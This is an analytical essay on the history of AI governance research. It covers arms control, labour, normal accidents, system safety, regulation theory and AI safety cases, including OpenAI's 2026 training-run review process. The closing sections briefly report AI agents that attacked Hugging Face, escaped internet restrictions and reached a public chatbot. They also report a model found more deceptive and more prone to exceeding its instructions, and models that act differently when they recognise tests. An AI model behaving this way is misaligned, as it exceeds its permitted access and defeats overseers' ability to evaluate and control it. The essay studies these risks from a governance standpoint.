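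Some of its members also worked on verification. In 2013 Altmann and Mark Gubrud, another physicist, proposed that armed forces keep a record of the human decision behind each attack. They would give a treaty organisation a digital fingerprint of each record, so that inspectors investigating an incident could tell whether anyone had altered the record. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme for AI training also relies on records that inspectors can check afterwards.

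Gubrud also made the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security that discussed arms races. Dafoe's agenda covers the risks of that technology but doesn't cite the paper.

### How serious were the omissions?

The simplest defence is that a small, new field had to choose what to cover. Zwetsloot already expected teachers to cut his syllabus considerably, and Dafoe advised researchers to favour questions that others had neglected. Autonomous weapons had a campaign and diplomatic talks by 2018, so leaving them mostly to others fit Dafoe's advice. Zwetsloot still assigned a book by Paul Scharre and an article by Rebecca Crootof on autonomous weapons, and his readers could have learned about the campaign from Scharre's book.

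Some of the older work also concerned systems very different from today's. Parnas's criticism of hand-written rules doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which learn from data. His point about testing has lasted better because it applies to both kinds of software. Smith worried that a machine's model of the world would be wrong, while AI safety researchers usually worry more that it will pursue the wrong goal.

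These defences are weaker for Altmann's work. In 2017 he and the political scientist Frank Sauer published an article in *Survival*, a well-known journal of strategy, arguing that opposing autonomous weapons could react to each other and escalate a crisis before people could intervene. Dafoe raised the same danger a year later. The article was recent, easy to find and relevant. Preventive arms control would also have been useful, because it offered a worked-out procedure for limiting a technology whose military uses are still uncertain, a problem both documents raise.

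Someone who read only the syllabus could have found the earlier debate by looking up other work by two of the writers it lists. Herbert Lin, listed for a chapter on cyber weapons, had written about missile defence software in *Scientific American* in 1985. Rebecca Slayton, listed for an article on the offence–defence balance in cyberspace, had published a history of the whole dispute in 2013. It is therefore harder to argue that AI governance researchers reinvented these ideas in isolation, since some of them may well have known the debate and not thought it worth citing.

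### Labour, political economy and the Global South

By contrast, the agenda covers labour at some length. Dafoe cited forecasts of how many jobs automation might eliminate and research on labour's falling share of national income. He also cited evidence of political effects. In one study of 17 European countries, people whose jobs were easier to automate gave more support to redistribution. A similar study of 15 European democracies linked exposure to automation with support for nationalist and radical-right parties.

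Almost all of this research describes workers as people whom technology affects. An older tradition studied how employers and workers fight over the technology itself. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. In one, a skilled machinist made a part while the machine recorded the movements. In the other, engineers wrote the instructions in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred the second partly because it took control away from the shop floor. His critics replied that it was also better for making complicated aircraft parts. The dispute is relevant to AI because companies can often choose between a tool that helps their staff and one that replaces them.

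The agenda also leaves out the people whose work goes into AI. Dafoe listed the main inputs to AI progress as computing power, talent, data, insight and money, and noted that a single large dataset had sometimes produced a sudden jump in ability. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much of the progress in image recognition, depended on almost 50,000 people in 167 countries who worked online for small payments. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman had studied this kind of labour, and in 2013 they described a website they had built so that workers could warn each other about employers who refused to pay. Their research was available when Dafoe wrote the agenda and would have helped.

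Political economy is less clearly an omission. Zwetsloot left international economic competition to Dafoe's agenda, which gave it a section of its own. Dafoe discussed monopolies, tax competition between countries and "AI nationalism", in which governments support their own national companies. He also explained that large firms tend to stay ahead because better AI attracts more customers, whose data improve the AI further. Critics of "platform capitalism", such as Nick Srnicek, had made much the same observation, though Dafoe did not rely on them for it. The main thing he missed was their argument about who ought to own the data and the machines.

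Dafoe gave workers a more active part in his later handbook chapter. He wrote that people who fear displacement may resist a technology, and that the effects of their resistance can range from minor regulations to revolutions. He also wanted the field to welcome people with different motives, and expected solutions to come from many disciplines.

Poorer countries receive the least attention. The national strategies in Zwetsloot's syllabus are those of China, the United States, Russia, France and the European Union. Developing countries other than China come up mostly as states that might acquire dangerous weapons. Dafoe noted that countries without an AI industry feared being shut out of the industry's most profitable parts, citing one article on data and economic development. Some of the best-known work on the subject came too late for either document, including "Decolonial AI" (2020), by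 Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, which compares the AI industry's treatment of poorer countries with colonial rule.

Both documents cite Emanuel Adler, but they leave out his 1987 book *The Power of Ideology*, about attempts by Argentina and Brazil to become less dependent on foreign technology. From the late 1970s, Brazil kept foreign companies out of its market for small computers so that local ones could grow. Adler gave much of the credit to a small group of technically trained officials and academics who won over a military government. He made a similar argument about American arms controllers in his 1992 article on the missile defence treaty. Brazil ended the policy in the early 1990s, after years of complaints that local machines were expensive and out of date. The policy, which had mixed results, was one earlier answer to a question Dafoe asked about AI: whether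 a country like Canada could keep the benefits of its investment or would lose its best people to Silicon Valley.

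## Safety engineering and the study of regulation

Dafoe's agenda and Zwetsloot's syllabus made little use of safety engineering, although by 2018 sociologists and engineers had been explaining disasters in power stations, aircraft and chemical plants for decades. Legal scholars and economists had studied for as long how a government can make a company careful when the company understands its own plant better than any inspector. AI governance researchers eventually used both bodies of research, in some cases earlier than their critics suggest.

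### Normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at a reactor on Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because a gauge made it seem that the reactor had too much water, the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

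The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Their parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, which Perrow called "interactive complexity". They also have "tight coupling", meaning that one step follows another so quickly that a problem spreads before anyone understands it. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but has plenty of slack. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact, and the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device.

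Perrow did not explain every disaster this way. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger note that he blamed the Bhopal chemical leak, the *Challenger* explosion and Chernobyl on serious management failures.

Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers. Staff need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but a tightly coupled system needs everyone to follow a strict drill. He thought no organisation could do both. The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied that some organisations did. From the mid-1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which they called "high-reliability organisations". On a carrier, rank decided who gave orders on a quiet day, but during flight operations people deferred to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor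 could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, and their officers encouraged them to report their own mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at several bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan thought near misses like this one supported Perrow's theory, though a defender of the air force could point out that no weapon exploded.

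The two schools were less opposed than this suggests. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies Perrow's theory to AI, quotes La Porte's view that studies of normal accidents help counter decision-makers' unrealistic assumptions about systems they only nominally control.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that both schools confused safety with reliability. A system can fail even when every part works as specified. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft descending to Mars. Its sensors and software worked as designed, but the software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines.

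Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole system, including managers and regulators as well as machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists the four things that Leveson says a human or automatic controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, information about its state, and an accurate enough model of how it works. The operators at Three Mile Island had the right goal and working controls, but misleading information left them with the wrong model.

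Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, uses the example of a Tesla that drove into a lorry in Florida in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The company said that neither its Autopilot software nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. American investigators found that the software could not identify a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Under Leveson's approach, engineers could keep the software off roads with crossing traffic, or make it stop the car when the driver looked away, rather than only telling drivers to be careful.

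This approach also explains why multiplying the failure rates of separate parts can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has three safeguards and each fails in one emergency out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one emergency out of a million. But if one emergency in 1,000 involves a power cut that disables all three, they fail together about a thousand times as often.

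Organisations can also get used to danger. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Some engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail, but conditions at NASA and its contractors obscured the warning. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

### A safety case for an oil platform

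A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. It extended them to offshore oil in 1992, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Suppose an oil company claims that all 100 people on a platform could survive a gas fire. A very short version of its case, with invented figures, might look like this:

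| Argument | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Valves cut off the gas, so the fire burns out within an hour** | Records of monthly valve tests | Would the explosion that starts the fire also damage the valves? |
| **Everyone can reach the living quarters in 10 minutes** | Timed drills, including some at night | Which routes might the fire block? |
| **The quarters keep out heat and smoke for two hours** | Furnace tests of the walls | Did the company test the doors as well? |
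| **Boats can take everyone off in another 90 minutes** | Full evacuation drills | What happens in a storm? |

Reaching the quarters and leaving by boat takes 100 minutes, within the two hours. If the company later adds 40 people and the evacuation takes proportionally longer, the total rises to 136 minutes and the argument fails, even though nothing on the platform has broken. So the company has to update the case whenever the platform or its use changes.

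British law requires companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop adding precautions when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry and found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Safety engineers call a document like this "paper safety".

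### How governments make companies careful

Someone must have the power to reject a safety case. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's powers in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, fines, criminal charges, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. A regulator should start at the bottom, move up if the company won't cooperate, and come back down when it does.

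The middle of the pyramid matters because threats of extreme penalties are hard to believe. If a regulator's only penalty is to close a power station that supplies a whole city, the managers can be fairly sure it won't. This is Schelling's problem of threats that aren't credible, applied to domestic regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite took part of their answer from game theory, in which a player who cooperates first and punishes only cheating often does well.

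In 2003, the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer asked what rules should require and distinguished three kinds, based on whether the government controls a company's methods, results or planning. The AI examples below are illustrations.

| Kind of rule | In a food factory | Works best when | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology-based** | Use an approved oven | Companies are alike and the regulator knows the best method | Train models without live internet access |
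| **Performance-based** | Keep bacteria below a set limit | The regulator can measure results cheaply | Keep a model's success at a dangerous task below a set limit |
| **Management-based** | Find where contamination could enter, then write and follow a plan to prevent it | Companies differ and results are hard to measure | Write and follow a safety plan |

Management-based regulation uses what companies know about their own operations. It works only if officials can tell a serious plan from mere paperwork, and if companies have their own reasons to carry it out. Its effects may also fade. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that toxic releases fell further in American states that made factories plan to reduce them, but she could detect the difference for only about six years.

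A regulator that depends on companies for information may come to serve them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which scholars call regulatory capture. If a rule is worth $20 million to each of five companies and costs 50 million customers $2 each, the companies will hire lobbyists, and most of the customers will never hear of the rule. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and letting them join its negotiations.

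The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to distinguish regulatory capture from a regulator's ordinary dependence on a company. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing, under commercial pressure, suppressed many safety activities around a new flight-control system. Boeing told regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the MAX version worked differently in ways pilots did not know about. Two crashes killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, partly because it had too few experts.

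### When AI researchers took up these ideas

Perrow's idea of normal accidents entered AI governance research early. In 2018, the year of Dafoe's agenda, Matthijs Maas presented a paper whose title adapted Perrow's term to "normal AI accidents". He argued that opaque AI systems can interact quickly and unpredictably, so regulators should prepare for accidents as well as misuse. Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda on existential risk also discussed Perrow.

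System safety took longer to influence AI governance, and in 2022 Dobbe wrote that its lessons had "yet to be absorbed" in either AI research or policy proposals. He complained that work on AI safety concentrated on the model and neglected the people and institutions around it. He gave the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores. Officials had no safeguard that would have shown them how the accusations were harming innocent families.

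Kroll and colleagues were still making this complaint four years later. They say that people worried about AI often assume that safety "must be reinvented from scratch", and cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others as examples. This is too strong for Hendrycks at least, since in 2022 he and Mantas Mazeika published a guide to reducing extreme risks from AI that drew openly on hazard analysis and system safety. Kroll and colleagues also reject the whole question of disaster from hypothetical future AI, which would give researchers who study it little reason to consult them.

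By the mid-2020s the vocabulary was common. The 2025 International AI Safety Report defined system safety to include organisations and human factors, and its contributors included John McDermid, a veteran safety engineer at the University of York. Dobbe responded to the report with *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). So the dispute had moved from whether AI researchers knew about system safety to whether they used it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites Perrow and Vaughan, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from Vaughan's phrase.

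Researchers began drawing comparisons with particular regulators as new laws became a prospect. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing the developers of the most capable models, as governments license airlines and power companies. Hatz describes lessons from domestic nuclear safety as a relatively new part of the literature, perhaps because the EU's AI Act and the new AI institutes created demand for practical advice. Some researchers she reviews want developers to show that certain risks are below a set level before proceeding. Others study how nuclear law makes operators liable for accidents but limits what they owe, or how airlines report near misses. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) drew on liability rules for nuclear energy and aviation software to propose documentation for advanced AI.

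Ideas from regulation research are harder to trace, because legislators could take them from existing law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. This is management-based regulation, but Hatz traces the Act's approach to product safety law. Coglianese applied his theory to AI in a 2025 article with Colton Crum. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Braithwaite had proposed this kind of "enforced self-regulation" in 1982, with companies writing their own rules and the government enforcing them. Anthropic and others started writing such frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and there is no sign that they took the idea from him, so they may have reinvented it.

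Regulatory capture has received less attention. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper, and 15 of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. Interviews like these can reveal what experts fear but not how often companies succeed in setting the agenda.

### Are AI safety cases really safety cases?

AI governance researchers openly borrowed the idea of safety cases from other industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a GovAI paper, Buhl, Sett and colleagues pointed to their use in aviation and nuclear power. Earlier that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues had cited their use in six British industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their policies, and Britain's AI institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

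Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing badly wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in test flights. One example of an AI safety case used only test results to support its claim that a model posed no new cyber risk, and gave no argument that those results were sufficient.

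These departures weaken the argument for borrowing safety cases at all. AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but those industries used the full method. If the AI version drops most of that method, the record is no longer evidence that the AI version will work. Feakins and colleagues still want to keep the idea, and they sketch a safety case that covers development, release and later monitoring.

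Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised safety cases for a different reason. He thought that asking a company to argue for a conclusion would distort its thinking, and that it should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start. The Nimrod inquiry suggests that Greenblatt's worry applies to proper safety engineers too.

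### OpenAI's plan for training runs

In September 2026, after some of its agents had attacked Hugging Face and another had got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI proposed using safety cases earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

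*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. Someone outside the group that wrote the case for a run writes a dissent looking for weaknesses in it, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alarm within a set time, the run stops automatically. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings after serious incidents.

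This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late. But The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside and outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

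The people with vetoes all work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff, who are part of the company too. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Its members would know the technology better than any official, but they would be writing rules for themselves. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, outside groups would have a seat on the body and a government would enforce its rules.

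OpenAI has since suggested that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures. Coglianese and Lazer would regard this as a poor setting for a performance-based rule, because the regulator could not reliably measure the result.

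### Unknown failures and changing models

The main objection to all these methods is that they suit machines with known faults and a fixed design. Developers cannot list every way a new AI model might go wrong, and they replace models within months. OpenAI bases its caveat about rigour on the unexpected complexity that appears at each new level of ability. Feakins and colleagues concede that mathematical proofs of correctness, already difficult for ordinary software, will probably be hard to produce for large neural networks.

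Safety engineers can answer part of this. Perrow studied accidents that nobody foresaw. Leveson's method starts from states that a system must never enter, so engineers do not need to predict every route to them. For example, a developer who does not know how a model in training might try to reach the live internet can still decide that it must never do so. When one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot in September 2026, the company could recognise a violation at once, although it had not foreseen the gap that let the agent through. But the rule did not close that gap, and Mowshowitz doubts that any list of remaining risks would be complete enough for a very capable system.

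Frequent changes are less of a problem if developers update the safety case each time, as an oil company must when it adds people to a platform. They can't assume that evidence about one model applies to the next. Boeing made this kind of mistake when it argued from the military tanker. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions, and cancelled the release.

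Updating does not solve the problem of extreme harm. Engineers usually combine the chance of an accident with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else. They suggest using the British test of reasonable practicability instead. However, if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing it, and under this test a developer could never stop adding precautions. Somebody would have to decide how much of this risk to accept, and a company that profits from the model is poorly suited to make that decision for everyone else.

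AI models may also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, so OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to track whether they do. By contrast, the wall of an oil platform behaves the same way in a furnace test as in a fire. Safety engineers have some experience with people who game inspections, but much less with equipment that might. Developers can rely more on barriers that work however the model behaves, such as cutting off its network connection, though a model will eventually need some connection to be useful to customers.
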